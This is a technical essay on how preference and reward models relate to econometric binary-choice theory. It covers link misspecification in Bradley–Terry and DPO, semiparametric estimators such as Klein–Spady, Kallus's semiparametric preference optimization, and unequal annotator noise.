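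A reward model can get by with less than correct ratios if all it has to do is put responses in the right order. For this purpose there is a result that puts no condition on the features. Take one prompt and let each response have its own reward, free of any network. Let n(y, z) be the number of comparisons between responses y and z, and p(y, z) the share that y wins. As in the previous section, the logit's prediction errors have to cancel for each coefficient. The coefficients here are the rewards, so for every response y

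Σ n(y, z) · [ σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z) ] = 0, summing over all z

At the best fit, every response has as many predicted wins as actual wins. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

Suppose annotators see every pair equally often. The average win rate of y then equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z, counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie. This average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their win rates. If the true probabilities are F(V(y) − V(z)) with one increasing link F, the win rates also rank responses by their true utility V, so the fitted order is correct whatever F is. This holds even if the pairs are not exactly balanced, as long as both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. *Distributional Preference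 Learning* (2023) shows that the fitted rewards still rank responses by win rate when large rewards are penalized.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove a similar result without assuming any link function. They assume only that a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. If we know only that the better player is more likely to win when the two meet, win rates can give the wrong order.

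### How uneven sampling breaks the ranking

Suppose four responses have true utilities of 2.2 (A), 2.0 (B), 1.1 (C) and 0 (D), again with normal errors, and annotators compare only B with D, A with C, and C with D. The logit estimates a utility gap of 3.76 between B and D. It estimates gaps of 1.85 between A and C and between C and D, so A leads D by only 3.70. The logit therefore ranks B above A, even though A is the best response, because it inflates one large utility gap proportionally more than two smaller ones.

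Unlimited data would not correct the ranking, and the logit would fit held-out comparisons of the same pairs perfectly. But if annotators had compared all six pairs equally often, A would have won 81 percent of its comparisons and B 74 percent, and the logit would have ranked them correctly. Tang and colleagues likewise find that uneven matching can produce a wrong order even with unlimited games.

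The damage is limited as long as the compared responses are not too far apart. In the table, the fitted gap is between 1.60 and 1.88 times the true gap when the true gap is at most two standard deviations. If each response is linked to D by upward steps of at most that size, the logit can reverse the order of two responses only when their true leads over D differ by less than about 18 percent. With steps of up to four standard deviations, that margin grows to 62 percent.

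Developers often draw both responses from the same model, which satisfies the sampling condition. Pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's violates it, but the logit can still be correct. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two distributions. The reward of a response is then the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. The 125,000 OLMo 3 pairs labelled by model size fit this description, provided later filtering did not make the two responses dependent. For these pairs, the reward measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given response, which may or may not be what people want.

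Evidence from real comparisons also suggests that the link matters little for prediction. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all of them. The test doesn't identify which assumption failed. They then compared how well different rating systems predicted the next result. Glicko, which uses a logistic link, and TrueSkill, which uses a normal one, had average losses within 2.5 percent of each other on every dataset. TrueSkill did better on five and Glicko on three. More flexible systems that drop the single score per player often predicted worse, because most players had too few games to support the extra parameters. Preference datasets are sparser still, so noisy estimates are probably a bigger problem for developers than a slightly wrong link.

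### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it gives the higher reward to whichever response is truly better. The Bradley–Terry model is also meant to estimate the choice probabilities correctly. For order consistency, Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators choose correctly more often as the true gap between responses widens, by the same rule for every pair. Under this assumption, a model that agrees with nearly all the annotations also agrees with the true order most of the time. Their bound applies only if the model matches more than 85 percent of annotations, which it can't achieve where annotators often err.

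As an alternative, they propose an ordinary classifier that takes a single response and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, with the log odds of winning as the reward. With random pairing, this reward again ranks the responses to a prompt by their win rates, so its target order is the same as that of the Bradley–Terry fit.

Their experiments used six small language models and more than 12,000 training runs. An existing reward model simulated the annotators, with noise that made 5 to 38 percent of the labels wrong. They scored each new reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses. Classifiers generally did better, but the Bradley–Terry model outperformed them when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. Because the simulated annotators followed a logistic link, the experiments compare how well the two methods handle noise when the Bradley–Terry link is correct,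 and they provide little evidence about what happens when it is wrong.

Picking the best of 500 responses only requires rewards that rank them correctly, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward gaps. An increasing transformation of the rewards preserves the order of the responses but can change which of two risky strategies has the higher average reward.

In a later test, *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) found more harm, with most methods built on a logistic link losing performance when the simulated preferences followed a linear one. A linear link departs from the logit much further than the probit does, because it can reach certainty at a finite gap in scores, where the log odds are infinite. The paper's own method needs only to know which response in each pair the majority prefers. No choice of link helps if preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, C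 over A), because, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, no single score per response can represent them.

### Near-certain preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied preference models when choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose A beats C in 99 percent of comparisons, B beats C in 98 percent, and nobody compares A with B. A logit infers that A beats B 67 percent of the time. If training instead leaves the probability that A beats C at 98.01 percent, the prediction for A against B falls to 50 percent. If training leaves it at 99.99 percent, the prediction rises to 99.5 percent. (The paper gives 96 percent, but its formula yields 99.5.) Near 99 percent, a small change in the probability that A beats C changes the prediction by about 22 times as much.

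Sampling error alone is enough to make the prediction imprecise. In 1,000 comparisons of A and C, A loses about ten, so a 95 percent interval for the prediction runs from 52 to 79 percent even with perfect data on B and C.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth, symmetric link has this sensitivity somewhere near certainty, so changing the link does not remove it, though it does change the prediction. A probit fitted to the original figures predicts that A beats B 61 percent of the time instead of 67. If the first figure is 99.99 percent, it predicts 95 percent instead of 99.5. The predictions differ because each depends on a small difference between two large gaps, and the links disagree about large gaps.

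They also trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO) on made-up preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. One animal beat a second in 99 percent of the data, and they varied how often the second beat the third. Comparatively small changes in the data swung the trained model's preference between the first and the third, a pair that was not in the training data, from near 0 to near 1. Some swings occurred where the theory did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli attribute to the model's existing biases and to imperfect optimization. The experiment shows that DPO can be unstable on lopsided data, but it doesn't isolate the link as the cause.

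### Do text features meet the condition?

Li and Duan's result would be reassuring for reward models if the feature differences between responses were normally distributed. They may be approximately normal along most directions, because a last layer has thousands of features, and a sum of many small, loosely related contributions tends towards a normal distribution.

The direction of the reward is atypical, however, because training shapes the features so that a few of them carry much of the reward. Some of these are close to yes-or-no, such as whether the response refuses, whether the code runs, or whether the answer is right. Prompts also differ in what varies between their responses. Two answers to an arithmetic question differ mainly in correctness, while two poems differ mainly in style. Pooling such prompts gives a cross-shaped cloud of differences instead of an ellipse, even if the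 differences are normally distributed within each kind of prompt. The example with sources and correct answers is the extreme case of this pattern.

Exact rescaling is therefore unlikely. To look for failures of the condition, a developer can sort comparisons by fitted reward gap and plot the average difference in each important feature against that gap. If the condition held, every plot would be a straight line.

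A wrong error distribution can do more harm when the comparisons are more lopsided. Where annotators split 60 to 40 or 70 to 30, the common link functions are so nearly proportional to each other that using the wrong one distorts trade-offs by a few percent at most. The risk is greater when many pairs are near-unanimous, such as a safe response compared with a plainly dangerous one, because the reward model may then have to weigh a feature learned from those pairs against one learned from close calls.

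## Estimators that learn the error distribution from the data

Fitting a logit or a probit requires choosing the error distribution beforehand. Horowitz and Savin (2001), in *Binary Response Models*, call the assumption that the analyst knows the functional form "restrictive and unrealistic". With semiparametric estimators, the analyst still specifies which features enter the utility and how, but estimates the link from the observed choices instead of assuming an error distribution.

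### The single-index model

As before, z is the difference in features between two options and θ the weights. The single-index model says that

P(first option chosen) = G(t), with t = θ · z

where G is an unknown function. Features can affect the choice only through the index t. If driving saves 10 minutes on one trip and 40 on another, but the extra cost makes the two indexes equal, then the share of people who drive must be the same on both trips. Newey (2007), in *Semiparametric Models and Estimators*, states what this requires of the errors: their distribution may depend on the features, but only through the index. The model therefore rules out noise that varies with the features in any other way.

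When the link G is unknown, the researcher can't recover the location or the scale. Doubling every weight and stretching G horizontally by a factor of two leaves all the probabilities the same, so the researcher has to fix one weight and estimate the others relative to it. A constant, such as a general liking for cars, can't be separated from G either. Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, proved that no well-behaved estimator of the constant exists, even if we define the constant by requiring the errors to have a median of zero. Losing the constant doesn't matter for two responses shown in random order, since their comparison has none.

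The features must also vary enough. The annotators who value a cited source at 1 and a correct answer at 2 prefer the response with a source 84.1 percent of the time and the correct response 97.7 percent of the time, when the responses differ only in that feature. If we don't know the link, we can infer from these shares only that correctness has the larger weight, because some increasing curve fits both shares for any ratio above 1. Comparisons in which the features conflict identify the ratio. The annotators choose a correct answer without a source over a wrong answer with one 84.1 percent of the time, the same share as for a source alone. The two index gaps must then be equal, so correctness counts for exactly twice as much as a source. The logit, fitted to only the first two kinds of comparison, gave a ratio of 2.25.

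That exact answer depended on a coincidence. If the share had been 80 percent, we would have learned only that the ratio is below 2. A continuous feature makes the coincidence unnecessary, because some value in its range gives a comparison with a matching choice probability. Ichimura (1991), in *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models*, shows that when every feature is discrete, an interval of ratios can fit equally well. The continuous feature also needs enough range. If free parking is worth 30 minutes to commuters but time savings in the data run only from 0 to 20 minutes, no trip with parking matches a trip without it, and we can't learn from the data what parking is worth.

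### Four ways to find the weights

Six trips are enough to show how the first two estimators work. We fix the weight on cost at −1, so the index is in dollars and the only unknown is the value of a minute.

| Trip | Minutes saved by driving | Extra cost | Index at 15 cents a minute | Index at 30 cents a minute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $5 | −3.50 | −2.00 | bus |
| B | 20 | $5 | −2.00 | 1.00 | car |
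| C | 10 | $3 | −1.50 | 0.00 | bus |
| D | 20 | $4 | −1.00 | 2.00 | bus |
| E | 30 | $4 | 0.50 | 5.00 | car |
| F | 40 | $5 | 1.00 | 7.00 | car |

In 1983 the economist Stephen Cosslett proposed trying each candidate value and finding the non-decreasing link that makes the observed choices most probable. His method sorts the trips by index and gives each a driving probability of 1 if the traveler drove and 0 if not. Wherever a probability exceeds the next one, it merges the two and averages over all the merged trips. At 15 cents, trip B's 1 comes before the zeros of C and D, so the three merge at one third. The fitted probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, and the six choices together have probability 1/3 · 2/3 · 2/3 ≈ 0.15. At 30 cents, B comes after C, so only B and D merge, at one half. The joint probability rises to 0.25, so the method ranks 30 cents above 15.

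Aaron Han's 1987 method needs no link. It pairs every trip by car with every trip by bus and counts how often the car trip has the higher index. Of the nine pairs here, seven are in the right order at a value of time of 15 cents, and eight at 30 cents. No value of time gets all nine right, because D offers the same time saving as B for less money, yet D's commuter took the bus. The share of pairs in the right order is also called the area under the curve, or AUC. Robert Sherman later proved that the error of Han's estimator shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as it does for a logit, although its variance is generally not the lowest possible.

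Both criteria depend only on the order of the trips, so they change in steps. Here every value above 20 cents gives the same result. More data make the steps finer, but each step is still flat, so a gradient-based optimiser has no slope to follow.

Ichimura's estimator instead uses the fact that choices among trips with the same true index differ only because of the errors. Suppose a minute is really worth 30 cents, as in the original example, and a researcher tries 15 cents. A trip that saves 10 minutes for $1.50 and one that saves 40 minutes for $6 then both have a candidate index of zero, although 57 percent of commuters drive on the first and 77 percent on the second. Because the wrong value groups trips with different true indexes, choices within the group vary more than the errors alone would cause. The estimator chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between each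 choice, coded 0 or 1, and the average choice among other trips with a similar index.

Spady and Klein (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, use the same kind of local average but put it into the likelihood. The steps of what economists usually call the Klein–Spady estimator, which De Luca (2008), in *SNP and SML estimation of univariate and bivariate binary-choice models*, programmed for the statistics package Stata, are as follows:

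1. Choose candidate weights and compute the index t of every observation.
2. For observation i, estimate the choice probability from all the others:

   Ĝ(t_i) = Σ K((t_i − t_j)/h) · y_j / Σ K((t_i − t_j)/h), summing over j ≠ i

3. Insert these probabilities into the usual log likelihood.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the likelihood, estimating the link afresh each time.

Here y_j is 1 if person j chose the first option. The kernel K is a bell-shaped function that gives most weight to observations with an index similar to that of observation i, and the bandwidth h sets how similar they must be. The theory requires h to lie between n^(−1/6) and n^(−1/8), which is 0.32 to 0.42 for 1,000 observations. Observation i is left out so that a person's choice isn't used to predict itself. The likelihood is smooth because the kernel is, so an ordinary optimiser can maximise it.

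*Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients* estimates the weights without searching over possible values. In a single-index model, the slope of the choice probability with respect to each feature is proportional to that feature's weight, so averaging the estimated slopes gives the weights up to scale.

### Why an estimated link can cost so little

It seems that an error in the estimated link should carry over to the weights. For the Klein–Spady estimator it mostly doesn't, and the reason lies in how the predicted probabilities respond to the weights. When the weights change slightly, each observation's index moves, but the estimated link moves too, because the observations regroup. Ichimura shows that at the true weights the net change in the predicted probability is G′(t) · (z − m(t)), where m(t) is the average of z among observations with index t. In large samples the Klein–Spady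 estimate therefore solves

Σ (y_i − G(t_i)) · c(t_i) · (z_i − m(t_i)) = 0, with c = G′ / (G(1 − G))

Suppose we use a wrong function H in place of G. At the true weights, among observations with index t, y − H(t) averages G(t) − H(t) whatever the value of z, and z − m(t) averages zero. Their product therefore averages zero, so the true weights still solve the equation in large samples. An error in m(t) alone is also harmless, because y − G(t) averages zero. If both functions are wrong, only the product of their errors remains, and it becomes negligible if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The logit's condition multiplies the prediction error by z instead of z − m(t), so a wrong link generally does shift its weights.

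Cosslett (2005), in *Efficient Estimation of Semiparametric Models by Smoothed Maximum Likelihood*, gives the resulting efficiency bound, the lowest variance that an estimator can reach in large samples without knowing the link. The information per observation is

average over t of G′(t)² / (G(t)(1 − G(t))) · Var(z | t)

If the researcher knew the link, the average of z² at each t, or its matrix version, would replace the variance. When the link is unknown, observations provide information about the weights only to the extent that features differ among observations with the same index. Klein and Spady prove that their estimator reaches the bound for an unknown link.

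The bound is usually worse than when the link is known, but Cosslett (1987) found that the two bounds are equal when the index is linear and the features are jointly normal. In that case, assuming the wrong link also does no harm to the ratios.

### Simulations and applied comparisons with probit

De Luca simulated choices with two features of equal weight, so that the true ratio is 1, and estimated it 1,000 times under each of four error distributions. With 2,000 observations per run and the middle of three bandwidths, the results were:

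| Errors | Average estimate, probit | Average estimate, Klein–Spady | Mean squared error, probit | Mean squared error, Klein–Spady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |
| Skewed | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.0250 | 0.0048 |
| Symmetric, thin tails | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.0052 | 0.0073 |
| Skewed, heavy tails | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.0137 | 0.0048 |

With normal errors, the Klein–Spady estimator was 78 to 83 percent as efficient as the probit, depending on the sample size and bandwidth, which is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the data. De Luca cites 78 percent from Klein and Spady's own simulations. With skewed errors, the probit's estimate of the ratio was 10 percent too low, and a 5 percent test rejected the true ratio in 43 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for Klein–Spady.

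The third row matters more for preference data. The errors there are clearly not normal, yet the probit was both less biased and more precise. If the errors of two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric, so it lacks the skewness that caused the problems in these simulations. Symmetry alone doesn't make the logit safe, though, because a symmetric distribution can have two peaks.

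Ichimura's simulations also show that the gain depends on the error distribution. The true ratio was −2 and the features were exponentially distributed. With skewed and heavy-tailed errors, the root mean square error of the estimated ratio was 0.69 for the least-squares estimator and 1.24 for the probit. With normal errors, it was 0.53 for least squares and 0.35 for the probit. The comparison is approximate because the probit figures come from an earlier study by Cosslett that used a different search method.

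The estimates have moved less on real data. Gerfin (1996), in *Parametric and Semi-parametric Estimation of the Binary Response Model*, compared the probit with three semiparametric estimators, using data on whether married women in Switzerland and Germany take part in the labour market. Tests did not reject the probit on the Swiss data, and all the models gave similar results. Tests did reject it on the German data, yet the coefficients still varied little between methods. The predicted probabilities, however, differed systematically for part of the German sample. The probit would therefore have been nearly as good for finding which characteristics matter most, but it might have predicted individual women's behaviour wrongly.

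The coefficients changed little, so researchers had little reason to do the extra work. Ichimura estimated that computation took roughly n times as long as an ordinary nonlinear regression with n observations. Faster computers have since reduced that problem, but the researcher still has to choose a bandwidth and a continuous feature to fix the scale, and the likelihood can have several peaks. Ichimura also worried that slow estimation would make researchers less careful about specifying the utility, which could cause more bias than a wrong error distribution. *Comparing parametric and semiparametric binary response models* found that logit and probit still dominated applied work. *Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (2014) describes the Klein–Spady estimator as one of the most cited in the field but hard to implement, and so not very attractive to applied researchers.

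### A policy class that implies a single index

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies these estimators to language models. The developer sets a KL budget, a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference on average, and wants the policy with the highest average reward within it. For some β\*, the solution π\* has the same exponential form as with a KL penalty, so

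r(x, y) = β\* log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + an amount that depends only on the prompt

Now suppose annotators prefer y to y′ with probability F(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where F is unknown. The amount that depends on the prompt cancels, which leaves

P(y preferred to y′) = F(β\* t) = G(t)

t = log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − log(π\*(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))

This is a single-index model with the policy's log probabilities as the index. It holds for some policy in the policy class whenever that class contains π\*. DPO uses the same index but assumes the link is logistic.

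The unknown link absorbs β\*, so the comparisons no longer determine the size of the rewards. The KL budget replaces the missing information. After training, the developer takes the fitted policy π_θ and forms

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 − 1/β) · π_θ(y | x)^(1/β)

choosing β so that the policy just uses up the budget. This step needs prompts but no further comparisons. For a language model, Kallus approximates it by mixing the two models' next-token scores in the same proportions, which works well if the policies stay close to each other.

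The shape of the rewards is a harder problem than their size. An unknown increasing link can absorb any increasing distortion m of the index, but the policy tolerates only a change of scale. Kallus's identification condition relies on the fact that reward gaps add up. For three responses to one prompt,

t(1, 3) = t(1, 2) + t(2, 3)

Every policy in the class has an index with this property. If the true index is a function m of another policy's index, then m(u + v) must equal m(u) + m(v) for gaps u and v in that other index. When the comparisons include gaps of every size within the range, and small gaps to add to them, m must be a straight line through zero. The two indexes then differ only by a scale factor, so they give the same policy under the budget. The conflicting comparisons between sources and correct answers worked the same way. If each prompt had only two possible responses, there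 would be no sums to check. The data must also cover the responses that the new policy could write, which they do if annotators compare independent draws from the reference policy.

### Three learners

PSPO (profiled semiparametric preference optimization) follows Cosslett. It sorts the comparisons by the current policy's index, fits a non-decreasing link by merging neighbouring comparisons, trains the policy for some steps with that link, and then refits the link. Kallus proves that exact maximisation of the likelihood approaches the right policy as the data grow, but gives no convergence rate.

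OSPO, the orthogonalized version, follows Klein and Spady in estimating the link with a kernel. As in the econometric case, errors in the estimated link affect the policy only through products of small terms. However, the kernel estimate need not be increasing, so an index and its negative fit equally well, and one of them would train the policy to minimise the reward. A final check of whether the index correlates positively with the annotators' choices determines the sign.

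RSPO is Han's ranking method. Let s_i be the amount by which the policy's index favours the winner over the loser in comparison i. DPO penalizes each comparison with log(1 + exp(−s_i)). With a symmetric link, RSPO instead checks whether s_i + s_j is positive for each pair of comparisons. If the policy favoured the winner by 2 in one comparison and the loser by 1 in another, the sum is positive and the pair counts as correct, because annotators will sometimes pick the worse response in a close call. If it favoured the winner by 1 and the loser by 2, the pair counts as an error. Pairing comparisons tests the index at many levels, whereas the sign of each s_i alone would not be enough to identify a flexible reward.

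Since the count changes in steps, Kallus trains on log(1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j))) and calls the result pairs-of-pairs DPO. It is easy to run because a batch of B comparisons gives B² terms, but it uses a logistic curve again, and the proof for exact ranking doesn't cover it. Exact ranking itself has weaker guarantees than OSPO. For one fairly complex kind of policy class, halving the error bound takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with exact ranking. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

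### What the experiments test

Both of Kallus's experiments simulate the annotators, which makes it possible to change the link while keeping the reward fixed. The link is an average of two logistic curves shifted apart by s in each direction. It is as if every annotator leaned towards one of the two responses at random by an amount s before reading them. With s = 0, the link is logistic and DPO is correctly specified. The two experiments use curves of different steepness:

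| Reward gap | Small network, s = 0 | Small network, s = 1.5 | Language model, s = 0 | Language model, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% | 62.2% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% | 73.1% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 79.7% |

The first experiment trained a small neural network to choose among ten responses, using 1,000 comparisons, and repeated this 1,000 times. All methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift s grew towards 1.5, DPO's reward at a fixed KL budget fell. The reward of pairs-of-pairs DPO also fell, though somewhat less at small shifts. PSPO did less well overall, but its reward stayed roughly flat. OSPO did best at every shift.

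With so many repetitions, this is good evidence that a sufficiently wrong link can harm DPO and that estimating the link can prevent it. However, the link at s = 1.5 is extreme, with annotators close to guessing at a reward gap of 1 and almost certain at a gap of 2. The log odds per unit of reward rise about twentyfold between gaps of 0.5 and 2. When a logit is fitted to probit choices, the log odds per unit rise by less than a fifth between gaps of 0.5 and 2 standard deviations.

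The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with preferences on 5,000 prompts. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from the logistic, while the semiparametric methods declined less. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of these methods, and PSPO and OSPO were noisy. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. The experiment had four replications and used 64 prompts per evaluation, and the default run made only 25 updates to the model, covering 400 comparisons.

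This experiment also uses a much milder link. At s = 1.5, the log odds per unit of reward rise only from 0.60 to 0.68 as the reward gap grows from 0.5 to 2, so the misspecification is mostly a change of scale, which the KL budget corrects for DPO as well. At shifts of that size, differences between the methods could easily come from optimisation or chance. The experiment shows that the methods can run on a language model, but not whether they would improve one trained on human comparisons, which depends on the annotators' actual link.

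A flexible link also can't compensate for a policy class that is too small. In the one-parameter example from the discussion of DPO, the three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Suppose responses 1 and 3 are compared 50 times and each other pair 5 times. The best increasing, symmetric link then gives an average loss of 0.653 if the policy favours response 1 and 0.684 if it favours response 2. Cosslett's method minimises the loss, so it moves the policy away from response 2, the best response, as DPO did. If every pair is compared equally often, the losses are 0.693 and 0.649, and the policy moves towards response 2. Kallus notes that when the class does not contain the optimal policy, each of the three learners approaches its own best approximation, which may fit the preferences well and still be a poor policy.

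Kallus also sketches a procedure that needs less computation. It trains an initial policy, perhaps with PSPO, estimates the link once from that policy's index, and then trains again with that link fixed. The second stage looks like DPO with a different link. The theory for this procedure is unfinished, and the initial policy has to be good enough for the true link to be estimated from its index. A developer could still check the estimated link. If it is close to a stretched logistic curve over the gaps that occur in the data, replacing DPO's link would gain little.

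## When some choices are noisier than others

Semiparametric estimators can learn an error distribution of almost any shape, but they require its spread to depend on the features only through the index. Real choices often violate this condition. Annotators are more reliable when alert than when tired, and comparing two greetings is easier than comparing two proofs. Econometricians call unequal error spread heteroskedasticity.

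### Why unequal noise changes the coefficients

In the earlier example of commuters choosing between two routes that cost the same, 60 percent took the faster route when it saved 10 minutes and 75 percent when it saved 40. A logit with a single weight on time can match both figures if the errors are 1.48 times as spread out on the trips with the larger saving. With a weight of 0.0405 per minute, the index is 0.405 for the smaller saving and 1.62 for the larger one, and 1.62 divided by 1.48 is 1.10, the log odds of 75 percent. The logit with equal noise could not match both figures, and when fitted to equal numbers of both trips, it gave a weight of only 0.0285.

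Suppose each commuter had stated the dollar value of the faster route. The answers would be more scattered for the larger saving, but the errors would average out, so a linear regression would still find the right value of a minute. A choice, however, shows only whether the utility difference is above or below zero, and the share of people above zero depends on the average difference divided by the spread. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed that maximum likelihood is inconsistent when it wrongly assumes equal spread, and that its usual standard errors are wrong too.

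The bias is mildest when the amount of noise is unrelated to the features, for instance because some people are erratic on every question. Averaged over people, the choice probability still depends only on the index, so the unequal noise amounts to a wrong link function. If the features are also jointly normal, Li and Duan's result applies and all the weights shrink by the same factor. *Robustness of Binary Choice Models to Conditional Heteroscedasticity* (Ginker and Lieberman, 2016) simulated this case with noise that rose and fell over time. With 5,000 observations, each of the three probit coefficients averaged 0.72 of its true value, so the model still identified the more likely option.

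Ginker and Lieberman state their theorem without Li and Duan's condition on the features, but the result needs it. Suppose half of all annotators have logistic errors with a scale of 1 and half have logistic errors with a scale of 4. In each pair, the responses differ only in whether they have a source, which is worth 1, or only in whether they are correct, which is worth 2. Annotators then prefer the response with a source 64.7 percent of the time and the correct response 75.2 percent of the time. The fitted weight on correctness is 1.83 times the weight on having a source, instead of 2 times.

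### Modelling the noise

The heteroskedastic probit lets the spread of the errors depend on recorded variables w:

P(first option chosen) = Φ( θ · z / exp(γ · w) )

Maximum likelihood estimates θ and γ together. The variables in w can't include a constant, because that would only rescale θ. A feature that appears in both z and w affects the choice in two ways. Writing t for θ · z and s for exp(γ · w), Sarrias (2023), in *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R*, gives the change in probability per unit of feature k as

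φ(t/s) · (θ_k − t · γ_k) / s

where φ is the normal density. The term θ_k is the effect through utility. The term t · γ_k is the effect through noise, which pulls the probability towards 50 percent. When an option is already a strong favourite, the pull can outweigh a gain in utility, and the effect then has the opposite sign from the coefficient.

Sarrias repeats a textbook example that models whether 753 married women took part in the labour force. Each extra $10,000 of family income adds 0.424 to the index and 0.313 to the logarithm of the noise. For a woman without children whose family income is $20,000, another $10,000 raises her predicted chance of participating from 61 to 64 percent if her index is 0.5, but lowers it from 86 to 83 percent if her index is 2. The average effect over the sample is a rise of 6.9 percentage points. In an ordinary probit, the coefficient on income is 0.046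 and isn't significantly different from zero.

Keele and Park (2006) point out in *Difficult Choices* that the heteroskedastic probit is identical to a probit with constant noise and a utility of θ · z / exp(γ · w). Choice data can't distinguish the two, so they can't establish that income makes women's decisions less predictable. The commuters' figures of 60 and 75 percent, for example, would also arise if noise were constant and people cared less about each further minute saved. A wrong link can also make constant noise look unequal. In R-bloggers' *The Problem with Testing for Heteroskedasticity in Probit Models*, a heteroskedastic probit fitted to a million simulated logit choices indicated unequal noise, although the noise was constant.

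The heteroskedastic probit can also be unreliable, even with the right variables. In Keele and Park's simulations, the noise depended on two variables unrelated to the choice features. An ordinary probit halved both weights, which left their ratio correct. With 1,000 observations and the right variables, 95 percent intervals from the heteroskedastic probit contained the true weights in only 82 and 86 percent of runs. When a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 replaced one noise variable, the weights were 36 percent too small. They were 56 percent too small with a correlation of 0.7 and about 65 percent too small with the variable left out, both larger errors than the ordinary probit's. Maximum score, an older estimator, needs no model of the noise because it uses only which option people choose more often.

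Keele and Park also re-examined the study that introduced these models to political science. That study reported that people with conflicting values had more variable opinions on abortion, and its measure of value conflict was significant for five of seven questions. When Keele and Park used standard errors from resampling, the measure was significant for three.

### Taste or scale?

Groups with the same tastes can have different coefficients because their noise differs, as with the commuters in two towns. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, examined promotions among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional published article raised the log odds of promotion by 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women. This gap looks like discrimination, but every other coefficient was also smaller for women, as we would expect if unrecorded circumstances mattered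 more in women's careers.

In 1993, the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere had proposed a two-step test for comparing data sets in this way. The first step fits a separate model to each group, then a joint model in which the groups share their weights but can differ in noise. If the joint model fits nearly as well, the second step tests whether the noise differs. For the biochemists, the separate models have a combined log likelihood of −832.73 and the joint model has −836.28, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Requiring equal noise as well lowers the log likelihood to −838.53, a significantly worse fit (p = 0.03). Allison estimates that the noise was 26 percent lower for men.

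This estimate depends on the assumption that at least one underlying weight is the same for both groups. The data would fit equally well if the noise were equal and promotion committees gave 26 percent less weight to each of women's qualifications. Allison's test can detect only a difference in one weight relative to the others, so it would miss a proportional difference in all of them.

Unequal noise can mislead researchers even when they control the qualifications, for example by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's group. Neumark (2011), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, discusses an earlier finding that such studies can then show spurious discrimination in either direction. Suppose the errors are normal and both groups' applications fall one unit short of what an employer requires. A group whose errors have a standard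 deviation of 1 gets called back 16 percent of the time, and a group with a standard deviation of 1.5 gets called back 25 percent of the time, so the less noisy group seems to suffer discrimination. If the applications exceed the requirement by one unit, the figures are 84 and 75 percent, and the noisier group seems to suffer discrimination.

The same confusion arises between individuals. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues (2010) describe a scale heterogeneity model in which everyone has the same tastes but a different amount of noise. Each person's weights are the common weights multiplied by a personal scale. A more general version also lets each weight vary on its own. They compared these models on 10 data sets.

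If one commuter's weights are all half as large as another's, that commuter may be twice as noisy, or may care half as much about both time and money relative to everything the researcher didn't record. Hess and Rose questioned in 2012 whether models could separate the two explanations. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, showed that none of the available models does. A logit that gives each person their own correlated weights already allows for differences in scale, because scale differences are one source of that correlation. If a model allows the weights to be correlated only through scale, correlation from any other source will look like a difference in noise. A good fit from such a model is therefore weak evidence that some people choose more randomly than others.

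### Two prompts with the same reward gap

Mistaking a difference in scale for a difference in taste changes what a language model's policy learns. Suppose the better response has a reward 2 higher than the worse one on each of two prompts, but the noise scale is 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. Annotators choose the better response with probability σ(2) = 0.88 on the first prompt and σ(2/4) = 0.62 on the second. A reward model that assumes constant noise correctly estimates the first reward gap as 2 but estimates the second as 0.5. At β = 1, the policy then multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(2) = 7.4 on the first prompt and exp(0.5) = 1.6 on the second.

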